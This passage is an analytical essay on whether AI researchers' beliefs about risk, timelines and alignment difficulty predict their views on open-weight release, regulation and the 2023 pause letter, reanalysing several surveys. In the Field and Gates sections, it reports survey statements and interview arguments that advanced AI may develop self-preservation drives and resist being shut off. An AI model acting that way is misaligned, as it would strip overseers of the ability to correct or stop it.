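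Those who worry most about misuse have a simple case against releasing the most dangerous models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that a developer cannot take back published weights. Users can remove the safeguards, nobody can monitor use the way a company monitors its own service, and later improvements may give the model abilities that the original safety tests missed. Releasing a model with the skills of an expert virologist could let amateurs engineer a catastrophic biological weapon. The paper accepts that open weights have clear benefits, including for safety research, and recommends that developers weigh harms against benefits for each release.

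People who worry most about concentrated power may find closed models more frightening than open ones. A letter about open-weight models, hosted by Microsoft (2026), argues that relying on a few closed models leaves critical technology with a handful of providers and creates single points of failure. Closed models can also be broken into, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The letter adds that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' own. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this debate, but a researcher without one could accept the argument and conclude that the more dangerous AI is, the more important it is that no small group controls it.

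The belief that alignment is very hard could also support either more or less open release. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), some research on alignment and some on how models work internally requires direct access to a model's parameters. A researcher who thinks alignment is very hard might therefore want more people to have that access. Another researcher with the same belief might want less open release, because developers cannot recall every copy of a model that turns out to be unsafe or make sure every copy receives a fix.

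Two people who fear the same catastrophe may still disagree about open release, because the decision depends on how much a release would change the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that the right measure is this "marginal" risk, relative to closed models and other existing technologies. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% but thinks another open model would leave it unchanged, because similar models are already available. A second puts it at 2% but thinks the release would double it. The second researcher has a much stronger reason to oppose the release, despite giving a much lower estimate of the risk.

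Some reasons for favouring release have little to do with danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so without open weights people in poorer regions may miss out on the benefits. This argument could be more persuasive to researchers who think AGI is inevitable. Tech Brew reported that researchers with this view in the University College London survey were also more likely to see more benefits than risks, and people who expect large benefits have a reason to want them widely shared.

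These differences could hide a strong relationship between beliefs and release views. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers with high risk estimates, 50 mainly fear misuse, and 40 of them oppose open release. The other 50 mainly fear corporate power, and only 10 of them oppose open release. Half of the group therefore opposes it. If half of the researchers with low risk estimates also oppose it, the correlation between risk estimates and release views is zero. Yet among the researchers with high estimates, the kind of danger they fear correlates with their view on release at 0.6 and explains 36% of the variation.

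### Which surveys could separate the two worries

Detecting a pattern like this requires asking each respondent how large they think the risk is, which danger worries them most, and what they think about release. Several surveys included some of these questions, but their published results don't separate the two worries.

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how important it was to manage threats such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and how much they trusted particular companies to shape AI in the public interest. Their published analyses do not relate either answer to views on openness, so they do not show whether respondents who worried about misuse and respondents who distrusted the companies held different views on it. The sample would have been too small for that comparison, because each respondent saw only a random selection of threats, companies and parts of research. Probably fewer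 than 60 people rated both cyberattacks and the sharing of trained models.

The NLP Metasurvey asked all respondents the same questions, and 74% said that private firms have too much influence on the field. This belief, too, correlated with the release item at no more than about 0.28. An analyst with the individual answers could check whether, among researchers who found a catastrophe plausible, views on release varied with views on private firms. The wording of the release question would limit what this analysis could show, because the question mentions harmful use but not who controls the technology.

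The University College London survey has better data for this question because it covered both respondents' main worry about AI and their views on open-source models. Comparing those views by main worry would show whether researchers who fear misuse support open models less than those who fear corporate power. With 3,718 sorted answers, even a worry named by 5% of respondents would leave about 185 people to compare with the rest.

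## Statistical models of scientists' support for regulation

None of the surveys described so far reports how much of the variation in AI researchers' policy views their beliefs explain. Estimating this requires a model that includes both beliefs and other possible influences, such as age and politics. Social scientists built such a model for nanotechnology in 2009. The closest source for AI is Luye Bao's doctoral dissertation, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). None of its 17 tables reports a model of support for regulation, but its correlations are detailed enough to build one similar to the nanotechnology model. They imply that beliefs about AI's risks and benefits account for roughly 9% to 13% of the variation in scientists' views on whether existing rules for AI applications are sufficient.

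### How block regression works

A regression model predicts one of a person's answers from several others. It multiplies each of the other answers by a weight and adds up the results, using the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. In a block regression, the analyst adds predictors to the model one group at a time and credits each group with the resulting rise in R², the share of variance explained.

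Suppose 1,000 scientists rate their support for regulating AI from 1 to 5. A model with only age and gender has an R² of 3%. When the analyst adds political outlook and other values, R² rises to 12%, so the analyst attributes nine percentage points to values. Adding news habits raises it to 14%, and adding perceived risks and benefits raises it to 20%. The table compares adding the variables in this order with adding them in reverse.

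| Block | R² added, demographics first | R² added, perceptions first |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 3% | 1% |
| Values | 9% | 5% |
| News habits | 2% | 2% |
| Perceived risks and benefits | 6% | 12% |
| Total | 20% | 20% |

The answers and the total are the same in both columns, but perceived risks and benefits are credited with twice as much of that total when they enter first. This happens because the blocks overlap, and whichever enters first is credited with everything that both could explain. For example, if liberal scientists tend to see more risk, a scientist's politics and view of the risks each partly predict the other.

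With only two predictors, if *a* and *b* are their correlations with support for regulation and *c* is their correlation with each other, then R² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*abc*) / (1 − *c*²). For example, if economic conservatism correlates with support at −0.3, perceived risk correlates with it at 0.4, and the two predictors correlate with each other at −0.3, R² is 19.6%. If conservatism enters the model first, it accounts for 9% of the variance and risk adds 10.6 percentage points. If risk enters first, it accounts for 16% and conservatism adds only 3.6 points. The order would make no difference if the two predictors were uncorrelated (*c* = 0).

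The best order for entering the variables depends on what causes what, which we can't learn from the regression. If politics shapes how risky AI seems, and perceived risk then shapes support for regulation, entering politics first counts its whole influence, including the part that works through perceived risk. To test whether beliefs predict policy views, it is useful to enter them first, to measure how well they predict on their own, and also last, to measure what they add once we know a person's age, values and reading habits.

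### What the 2022 survey asked

Bao searched a database of academic publications for AI papers from 2010 to 2020 and emailed their corresponding authors at US institutions in March and April 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. Of the 29,655 people with working addresses, 2,352 (8%) completed at least four fifths of the survey. Bao analysed 2,199 of them, excluding people in the arts and humanities and those who said their work was unrelated to AI. About half worked in computer and information science, and many of the rest worked in fields such as medicine, biology and engineering. The sample is therefore broader than AI Impacts' sample of conference authors.

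Respondents rated several statements about regulation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, they disagreed that "existing regulations for AI applications are sufficient" (2.24) and disagreed less strongly that the rules for AI research are (2.71). They also disagreed that advancing AI quickly is more important than protecting society from its unknown risks (2.29), but leaned towards agreeing that regulation may significantly slow important scientific progress (3.22).

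Bao reports results for only one of the three beliefs in the common assumption, the size of the risks, and measured it by asking about social harms. Respondents rated from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain) how likely AI is to worsen inequality, give some people too much power, threaten personal liberties and displace workers. The average of the four was 4.8, close to "likely". None of the four concerned human extinction or loss of control, so a researcher who feared only those would count as seeing little risk.

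The questionnaire also included a question about the year when AI will reach human level, defined as "a machine being able to learn to do anything a human can do". Bao's tables don't include the answers to this question or to the most direct policy questions, which were about whether the US federal government should regulate each of ten applications, from chatbots and deepfakes to data-driven policing and lethal autonomous weapons. The survey had no question about alignment difficulty.

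These unreported answers would allow a direct test of whether timelines predict support for regulation. An analyst could average each person's answers on the ten applications and correlate the result with the year they gave for human-level AI. With about 2,000 answers, a true correlation of only 0.06 would be statistically significant about four times in five. The analyst would have to decide how to treat people who gave no year because they think AI will never reach human level. Some respondents had also just read an article about the social impacts of AI before they answered the question on timelines. Bao assigned the articles at random as part of an experiment, so the analyst could adjust for any effect they had.

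### Perceived risk and satisfaction with existing rules

Bao reports that scientists who perceived more risk tended to agree less that existing regulations for AI applications are sufficient, as the common assumption implies. The correlation was −0.33, so perceived risk alone accounts for about 11% of the variation in agreement. Perceived benefit had a correlation of 0.16 with agreement and accounts for less than 3% of the variation.

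Support for regulation has a stronger link with perceived risk than with expecting a catastrophe in the 2022 survey of language researchers, where the link could have been at most about 0.28. One possible reason is that current rules for AI applications bear more directly on jobs, liberties and inequality than on a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war. People who worry about biased hiring software can point to a gap in the law, but those who find a catastrophe plausible might have no particular rule in mind.

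Scientists who often read about the ethics and social effects of AI tended to be less satisfied with existing rules (correlation −0.19). Satisfaction tended to be higher among those who agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public (0.16) and those who found it useful to divide the sciences into hard and soft (0.15). We can use these correlations, and those among the predictors, to calculate the R² of a block regression that Bao did not publish.

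| Block | R² added, demographics first | R² added, perceptions first |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 1% | Less than 1% |
| Views on scientists and the sciences | 4% | 2% |
| Reading about AI's ethics and social effects | 3% | 2% |
| Perceived risks and benefits | 9% | 13% |
| Total | 17% | 17% |

Perceived risks and benefits explain more of the variation than any other block of predictors in either order of entry, and even when entered last they add more than the other three blocks combined. Almost all of this comes from risk, since adding perceived benefit to a model that already contains perceived risk raises R² by less than two percentage points. But the full model leaves about five sixths of the variation unexplained, so two scientists with the same age, gender, reading habits, view of science and beliefs about AI could still differ widely on whether current rules are good enough.

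The R² figures are approximate because the published correlations have only two decimal places. They also leave out political outlook, because Bao did not report its correlation with satisfaction. Including it would raise the total R² and might reduce the 9% that perceptions add in the last step.

Satisfaction with existing rules is also an imperfect measure of support for regulation. A scientist who thinks the rules are insufficient probably wants more of them, but may not trust Congress to write them or may prefer professional standards to new laws. Their dissatisfaction does not show whether they would support licensing powerful models or pausing AI development.

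### Politics, deference and news

Bao used one block regression to test what predicts perceived risk and another for perceived benefit. If perceived risk mostly reflected political outlook, its link with policy views would be weak evidence that beliefs about AI influence those views. The figures below are adjusted R², which corrects for the small rise that extra predictors produce by chance.

| Block, in order of entry | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit |
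|---|---|---|
| The other perception (benefit or risk) | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Age and gender | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Values | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention to news | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Research field and collaboration | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Total | 10.2% | 11.8% |

The values block contained economic ideology, social ideology and two attitudes to science. Conservative scientists saw less risk and more benefit in AI. In the model of risk, the standardised coefficients were −0.07 for economic conservatism and −0.11 for social conservatism. In the model of benefit, both were 0.10. These coefficients show how many standard deviations the predicted answer moves when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. A scientist who was very conservative on social issues would score about half a point lower on the seven-point risk scale than an otherwise similar one who was very liberal.

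That difference is too small for politics to have much effect on views about existing rules through perceived risk. If social conservatism increased satisfaction with existing rules only by lowering perceived risk, the resulting correlation would be about 0.04 (0.11 × 0.33). Politics might affect these views directly, for example through a general dislike of government intervention, but the published results do not show whether it does.

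The sample also leaned liberal, averaging 2.6 on economic issues and 2.2 on social issues, on a scale where 3 is moderate. It therefore contained relatively few conservatives, and a more balanced sample might have shown a stronger effect of ideology. Political differences over AI may be modest outside science too. Walter, Ophir and colleagues found in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* that Americans' views of AI science were less politicised than their views of climate science.

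Deference to scientific authority is the belief that scientists should have the main say in decisions about science. Bao asked three questions about it, but the answers did not form a reliable scale, so the analysis used only whether "scientists know best what is good for the public". Those who agreed more strongly saw less risk (−0.09) and more benefit (0.09) in AI. The related belief that science is the best way to understand the world had the largest coefficient in the model of benefit (0.22), but no significant relation to perceived risk.

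Attention to political news was the strongest predictor of perceived risk (0.16). Someone who paid "a lot" of attention would score about three quarters of a point higher on the risk scale than an otherwise similar person who paid none. Attention to science news was associated with slightly higher scores on both risk (0.07) and benefit (0.06). News coverage may make scientists more aware of social harms, but scientists who already worry about those harms may also follow politics more closely.

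These models explain about a tenth of the variation in perceived risk and benefit, so beliefs about AI do not simply follow from the political and scientific values that Bao measured.

### Scientists who see high risks and high benefits

Perceived risk and perceived benefit were almost unrelated in this survey (correlation −0.08), and many scientists scored high on both. Bao sorted respondents with latent class analysis, which groups people who give similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 41% of the sample, saw high risks and high benefits. The table gives each group's average agreement, on the five-point scale, with three of the statements on regulation.

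| Group | Share | Existing rules for AI applications are sufficient | Speed matters more than protection from unknown risks | Regulation may slow important progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risk, high benefit) | 41% | 2.19 | 2.29 | 3.32 |
| Supportive (low risk, high benefit) | 23% | 2.60 | 2.70 | 3.35 |
| Sceptical (high risk, low benefit) | 21% | 1.87 | 1.83 | 2.95 |
| Ambiguous (medium on both) | 9% | 2.38 | 2.35 | 3.21 |
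| Indifferent (fairly low on both) | 6% | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.05 |

The ambivalent and supportive groups had similar hopes for AI but differed in how much risk they saw. Compared with the supportive group, the ambivalent group was 0.41 points less satisfied with existing rules and 0.41 points less willing to put speed first. The ambivalent and sceptical groups saw similar risks but differed in their hopes. The sceptics were a further 0.32 points less satisfied with the rules and 0.46 points less willing to put speed first.

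Hopes play a larger role in these comparisons than the correlation of 0.16 suggests. Politics may explain part of the gap between the ambivalent and the sceptical, since the sceptics were the most liberal of the five groups on both economic and social issues. With the other predictors held fixed, each step towards conservatism on the five-point social scale lowered a scientist's odds of being sceptical rather than ambivalent by 28%, and each step on the economic scale lowered them by 25%.

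The ambivalent group's views on whether regulation slows progress were almost identical to the supportive group's. Ambivalent scientists can therefore think both that present rules fall short and that new ones would have drawbacks. An analyst who knew only that they saw high risks, or only that they expected large benefits, would miss one of these views.

Scientists in every group, even the supportive one, tended to disagree that advancing AI quickly is more important than protecting society from its unknown risks. Differences between groups are small compared with those within them. Group membership explains only about 8% of the variation in satisfaction with rules for AI applications. This is less than the 13% that the original risk and benefit scores explain together, because sorting people into groups loses detail.

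In 2025, Bao and colleagues published a further analysis of 2,352 AI scientists, apparently from the same survey. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 40.9% of scientists and 21.2% of the public were ambivalent, while 20.6% of scientists and 4.4% of the public were positive. The 2025 analysis also examined political ideology, deference to scientific authority and news use. The coefficients given above for these variables come from the dissertation.

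The ambivalent group is the largest in both analyses, but the sizes of the smaller groups differ. Sceptics made up 21% of scientists in the dissertation and 9.5% in the 2025 paper, while the ambiguous group grew from 9% to 28.8% and the indifferent group shrank to 0.2%. The dissertation reduced the seven possible answers to three levels before grouping scientists, and the 2025 paper used a different grouping method, latent profile analysis. The share of sceptics seems to depend on how the analyst draws the boundaries between groups.

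### Who should have a say in the rules

Bao also asked which of 13 groups should have a say if the United States developed new regulations for AI. Large majorities chose university scientists (91%), regulatory agencies (79%) and citizens (76%). Fewer chose Congress (61%), large technology companies (47%) or the White House (43%). Another latent class analysis divided the respondents into five types. The largest (30%) wanted almost everyone involved.

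Perceived risk predicted which type a scientist belonged to. The model adjusted for age, gender, research field, perceived benefit and its other predictors. Each extra point on the seven-point risk scale was associated with about 44% lower odds of being in the least inclusive type rather than the most inclusive. University scientists were the only group that most members of the least inclusive type supported. This type was also more common among scientists who thought existing rules for applications were sufficient, so many of its members may have seen little need for new regulations.

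Greater perceived risk sometimes went with wanting fewer groups involved. One type of respondent, 15% of the sample, strongly favoured involving university scientists, citizens and digital rights organisations, but only 3% of this type would give large technology companies a say and 9% would include law enforcement. Each extra point of perceived risk raised the odds of belonging to this type, rather than the most inclusive one, by nearly 60%, while each extra point of perceived benefit cut those odds by about 45%.

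This pattern fits a fear of concentrated power. Two of the four harms in the risk score were AI giving some people too much power and AI threatening personal liberties. A scientist worried about those harms would have reason to oppose letting technology companies and the police help write regulations. Scientists who mainly feared other harms might prefer different regulators, but the risk score combines all four harms, so the model cannot separate their effects.

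Beliefs about risk had no such influence on what scientists planned to do in their own work. Bao asked how likely respondents were to draw on social science when designing and evaluating AI, a practice the dissertation presents as a supplement to regulation. The block regression explained 20% of the variation in their answers. Bao entered the blocks in their presumed causal order. Risk and benefit perceptions came next to last and added only 0.1%, while attitudes to social science and to working with social scientists came last and still added 8.8%. A scientist may think AI is dangerous enough to need stricter rules without seeing social science as the way to make their own research safer.

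### The comparison with nanotechnology

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists and public differ on views about nanotechnology regulation* (2009) describes a survey that Scheufele and Corley led in May and June 2007. The survey covered 363 of the most highly cited and active US scientists in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Like AI today, nanotechnology was growing quickly, with little conclusive evidence about its risks.

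Unlike Bao, the nanotechnology team directly modelled support for regulation. Respondents rated one statement that academic nanotechnology research should be regulated and another that commercial nanotechnology research should be, and the team added the two scores. The team entered the predictors in three blocks.

| Block, in order of entry | R² added |
|---|---|
| Gender, discipline and political or social values | 15.7% |
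| Overall perceived risk and benefit | 6.8% |
| Perceived risks and benefits of specific applications | 9.4% |
| Total | 31.9% |

Scientists who saw higher overall risk supported regulation more, while overall perceived benefit made no significant difference. Economic conservatives supported it less, but social conservatism had no significant effect. The team suggested that scientists see regulation as protection for the public and therefore think mainly about the risks.

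Asking about specific dangers improved the predictions. Fears about privacy, defence, human health, terrorism, tiny robots and the environment were all associated with support for regulation, and the associations were strongest for defence and human health. Fear of job losses was not associated with support. Job displacement makes up a quarter of the weight in Bao's risk score, so the score might have predicted satisfaction with the rules better without it.

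Scientists who expected nanotechnology to help treat disease were also less supportive of regulation, while those who expected it to improve human abilities were more supportive. Perhaps the second group saw enhancement as valuable but potentially hard to control. These opposite effects could partly explain why overall perceived benefit had no significant relation to support.

The 15.7% for the first block overstates how much politics mattered. The block included ideology, gender and discipline, but also a question on whether advancing nanotechnology quickly is more important than protecting society from its unknown risks. Bao put almost the same statement to AI scientists but grouped it with attitudes to regulation. It is closer to a policy preference than to a general value, so it is not surprising that it helped predict another policy preference. The block was also entered first, so the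 15.7% includes all the explained variance it shared with perceived risk. The totals do not show how much of the 15.7% comes from economic ideology.

Perceptions of risk and benefit still added 16 points after that block, compared with 9 points at the end of the AI calculation. Part of the difference may come from the number of questions. With 363 respondents, each irrelevant predictor raises an ordinary R² by nearly 0.3 points on average, so a long list of specific risks and benefits would appear to explain a few per cent of the variance by chance.

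Politics mattered less in other research on nanoscientists. *Attitudinal Gap* (Su, Cacciatore and colleagues, 2013) combined a survey of leading nanoscientists with one of the American public. Perceived risk relative to benefit predicted attitudes to regulation in both groups, but scientists relied much less than the public on values such as ideology and religion. The scientists' views depended largely on how they thought regulation would affect scientific progress. Bao also cites work from 2016 that found no difference across the political spectrum in nanoscientists' support for regulating either academic or commercial research.

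These results may partly depend on which predictors each model includes. Suppose economic conservatives oppose regulation mainly because they expect it to slow research. Their opposition would appear to be an effect of ideology in a model without a question about slower research, but ideology would have little effect in a model that included one. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison release, Scheufele instead attributed the ideological divide less to scientists than to the lack of conclusive data on nanotechnology's risks. He said that policymakers who ask for advice on inconclusive findings will get scientists' personal views along with their professional judgement. If he is right, politics could matter among AI scientists as well, because the evidence on many of AI's risks is just as unsettled.

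AI scientists in Bao's survey also leaned towards the view that regulation may slow important progress, and they were less dissatisfied with the rules for AI research than with those for its applications. The nanoscientists were slightly more supportive of regulating commercial research than academic research, and Su and colleagues found them less willing than the public to regulate academic work. In both fields, scientists were more cautious about regulating research than about regulating its commercial use. A survey question about "regulation" in general would miss this difference, and scientists who disagreed might have different rules in mind.

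In both nanotechnology and AI, scientists who see more risk are less satisfied with existing rules or more supportive of regulation, and perceived risk predicts these views better than perceived benefit does. The nanotechnology percentages can't be applied to AI, because the research teams measured different policy views with different predictors. The nanoscientists also answered questions about health, privacy and the environment, where regulators already had agencies and procedures to build on. Their answers are a better guide to what AI scientists might think of rules for medical software or surveillance than to what AI scientists might think of a halt to the most advanced systems.

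## Smaller studies: correlations, interviews, open letters and a reading experiment

Bao's survey of AI scientists had no question about alignment difficulty. Field surveyed far fewer people, but asked whether humans can keep control of advanced AI and when to build AGI. People who thought AI would be easy to control tended to want AGI sooner, which fits the common assumption. But very few people answered some of the key questions, and one key statement is hard to tell apart from a policy view.

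### Preferred timing and belief in control

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people contacted had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Most of the safety researchers who replied had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

Respondents chose one of four answers about when to build AGI, from "never" to as fast as possible. About 7% chose "never". Three quarters of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry staff were more divided, and about 36% of them preferred rapid development. Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field linked each of five statements to one of two outlooks, that AI is a controllable tool or that it is an uncontrollable agent.

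| Statement | Agreed | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about | 57% | |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | Tool |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | Tool |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | Tool |
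| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | Agent |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Agent |

Field identified the outlooks by drawing a network of the answers, linking two only if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The three "tool" statements formed a cluster, and people who agreed with them tended to want AGI sooner. The two "agent" statements formed another, which Field associates with more caution about deploying AI.

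The clearest example is the statement about turning AI off. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the statement an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI. Field reports a similar pattern for other technical beliefs.

The map shows which statements go together but does not show that researchers fall into two camps. At least 20% of respondents must have agreed with a statement from each outlook, both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Correlations like Field's would also appear if researchers were spread evenly between the two extremes.

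### How far to trust the correlations

Field says the correlation between preferred timing and views on the seriousness of AI risk is among the strongest in the data, but does not give its size in the text. The largest correlation given there is 0.30, between familiarity with one safety concept and disagreeing that people can always turn AI off. The correlation with timing is presumably at least as strong, so views on risk would account for at least 9% of the variation in preferred timing. Fewer than 90 people answered the later questions, so a measured correlation of 0.30 could reflect a true correlation of anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.48.

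The gap between 3.4 and 1.8 is imprecise because only about six people chose "never", and sampling error alone could move their average by a point in either direction. If six of 86 respondents chose "never", that choice accounts for only about 4% of the variation in answers about turning AI off. Differences among the other three choices would add to this, but the text gives too few averages to calculate how much.

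The statement that risks are "overstated" is also a poor measure of belief, because whether someone agrees depends on whose estimate they have in mind. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% could reasonably call risks overstated after hearing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99%. The statement is also close to a policy judgement, since people who call a danger exaggerated often mean that it deserves less attention. A strong correlation between this answer and preferred timing may therefore arise partly because both answers express the same opinion.

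The statements about turning AI off and about self-preservation drives are better tests because they are claims about how AI systems will behave, and someone could accept either without taking a position on when to build AGI. So although the contrast on turning AI off comes from very few people, it is more useful evidence for the common assumption than the stronger correlation with views on risk.

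Testing many pairs of answers can produce false links, but this is probably a minor problem here. The nine statements and the timing question form 45 pairs. With 87 respondents, two unrelated answers would correlate at 0.25 or more in either direction about 2% of the time, so chance would add about one false line to a map of all 45 pairs. But Field's map includes only the five statements with the strongest correlations, and correlations chosen for their strength usually turn out weaker when someone repeats the survey.

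A few safety researchers may have produced part of the pattern. Every average that Field gives for them is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven rated the statements. They strongly disagreed that people can always turn AI off (average 1.29), and membership in this group accounts for roughly a tenth of the sample's variation on that statement. Since most safety researchers also wanted to wait for AGI, people from a single fellowship could have strengthened the correlation between the two answers. Recalculating the correlations without them would show how much they contributed.

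Someone who thinks AGI is decades away may answer the timing question with "eventually, but not soon" because they can't imagine building it sooner, not because they want anyone to wait. Many respondents could have read the question this way, because only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI. The fastest option also doesn't mention AGI, only "more powerful and more general systems", which a researcher might welcome without wanting AI that outperforms the best human scientists.

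### An experiment that tried to change beliefs

Field also ran an experiment to try to change respondents' beliefs, randomly assigning each one to read one of four texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that focused on other technologies, and a dramatic scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used for comparison, was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

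Respondents rated the nine statements again after reading. They became slightly more concerned about catastrophic risks, but Field found no significant effect of the texts. Field suggests that people may be defensive or find it hard to revise their views, and takes the result as evidence that researchers hold stable, coherent outlooks.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Suppose that respondents' answers before and after reading correlated at 0.8. Even if Field had combined the three warnings and compared them with the fourth text, the average answer would have had to shift by about half a point on the five-point scale for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few texts that take under five minutes to read would change experts' answers that much.

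The experiment can't show whether changing people's beliefs changes their policy views, because beliefs barely changed. Field also describes repeating only the nine statements after the reading, not the question about when to build AGI.

One written answer suggests that policy views can affect how people receive evidence. When asked what was implausible or problematic about the reading, a respondent objected to a policy rather than to any factual claim about AI, complaining that the United States was restricting AI development while enemy nations were overtaking it.

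An experiment on the American public in May 2024 tested the missing step. Of the 3,036 participants, 877 read a mock news article about the risks of AI, 829 read one about its benefits, and the rest read only a brief definition of AI. All of them then rated, on seven-point scales, how AI would affect areas of life such as jobs and health care, and how important it was for the federal government to regulate its development.

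The article about risks made expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative and raised support for regulation by 0.21 points, about a quarter as much. The article about benefits made expectations 0.40 points more positive but did not significantly change support for regulation. At the same ratio, it would have lowered support by about 0.1 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

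Support for further AI development may have changed more. According to the published text, the article about risks lowered it by 0.67 points, but identical figures appear for a separate question about whether benefits outweigh risks, so this number could be a misprint.

These results show that information about AI can change both the public's beliefs and its policy views. They don't prove that the change in beliefs caused the change in policy views, because the article about risks might have made regulation seem more appropriate without changing what people expected from AI. The study also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a check that could not be applied to those who read only the definition. AI researchers have heard many arguments about their own field, so they would probably react less to a 400-word article.

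### Interviews with machine learning researchers

Field based the nine statements on 42 transcripts from Vael Gates's interviews with 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022. Nearly all the researchers had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates asked when AI would become capable enough to replace all current human jobs, then presented two arguments about danger: that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off.

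At some point in the conversation, 75% said that such AI would arrive eventually. Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 55 accepted it at some point. Researchers who expected such AI to arrive were more likely to accept the first argument (correlation 0.28) and the second (0.27). Beliefs about whether advanced AI will arrive were therefore only weakly related to beliefs about whether it will be dangerous.

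The interviews contain much less about policy. Gates tended to raise the subject only if there was time left or the researcher seemed to feel strongly about it, and just 28 people answered. The most common response, given by 11 people, was that policymakers do not know enough about AI. Six said regulation was needed, and five wanted regulation that would not slow research.

The published analysis doesn't compare these answers with beliefs about AI. Most of the transcripts are public, so someone else could do so. But with 28 people, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to have a good chance of being detected. The sample would also overrepresent researchers who feel strongly about policy.

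Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Among the 50 who answered and gave a view on the first argument, 32% of those who accepted the argument and 31% of those who rejected it were interested in such work or already doing it. However, Gates often skipped the question with sceptics to avoid frustrating them, so the sceptics who answered were probably more open to alignment work than the rest. If we count everyone, including people Gates did not ask, the shares fall to 21% of those who accepted the argument and 10% of those who rejected it.

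Five to six months later, Gates contacted 86 of the researchers again and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. So at least 30 reported this effect on their beliefs but had done nothing new at work as a result. None of the 12 who acted had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research.

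The follow-up is better evidence of whether people act on their beliefs than of whether beliefs change policy views. Starting a project or learning a new method takes effort that changing one's mind about regulation does not. Gates did not ask whether anyone's policy views had changed, or in which direction their beliefs had moved. The follow-up also had no comparison group, and people who have spent an hour talking with a researcher may be inclined to say it affected them.

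More recent interviews show that people who share a concern can disagree about what to do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

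The 25 were nevertheless split on whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from governments or developers if crossed. Field and colleagues do not state the exact split in their summary, but if ten or more researchers opposed red lines, at least five of those opponents had named automation as one of the most severe risks. Some participants argued that certain remedies could be worse than the problem. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent, so the shared concern may have been enough for them to agree on a milder policy.

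This study is also too small to measure the link. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some joined on the recommendation of earlier participants. Most participants were worried about automation, and at most five held the opposite view.

### Why people signed the 2023 pause letter

We know that the signatories of an open letter took the same public position, but not what they believed. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter received more than 50,000 signatures within two months.

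Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked some of the first signatories why they had signed. They wrote the paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it was not peer reviewed. They emailed 143 signatories, received contributions from 37 and spoke to 21 of them.

Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because companies did not trust one another to stop.

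The signatories were more divided on whether a pause was necessary. Many sympathised with the idea, and one could not think of a case in which a six-month delay would have made the adoption of a technology worse. Others thought it was the wrong request. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and another signatory had not read all of it. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, or to give companies an excuse to be more cautious. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast, which is a much broader view than support for the letter's pause.

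A large majority did not share the letter's most extreme fears. Many worried more about misinformation, fraud, job losses or the concentration of power. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was an exception. He argued that people should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

Fear of extinction also did not reliably predict how much regulation the signatories wanted. Vardi considered present harms more pressing than doomsday, yet he was one of three people who raised the possibility of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Perilli, by contrast, wanted regulators to be able to inspect training data but did not want OpenAI to stop its work.

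Struckman and Kupiec also asked signatories about both their beliefs and their policy views in a questionnaire. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen. They also rated whether AGI was likely within a lifetime, whether AI would do more good than harm, and whether accidental misalignment was a greater concern than malicious use. The paper shows the results in separate charts and does not report how the answers relate to each other.

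Even with the individual answers, the questionnaire would be a weak test. If all 37 contributors had completed it, it would have had a good chance of detecting only correlations of about 0.45 or stronger. The respondents had also all signed the same letter, so their views on caution probably varied less than those of AI researchers in general, which would weaken any correlation.

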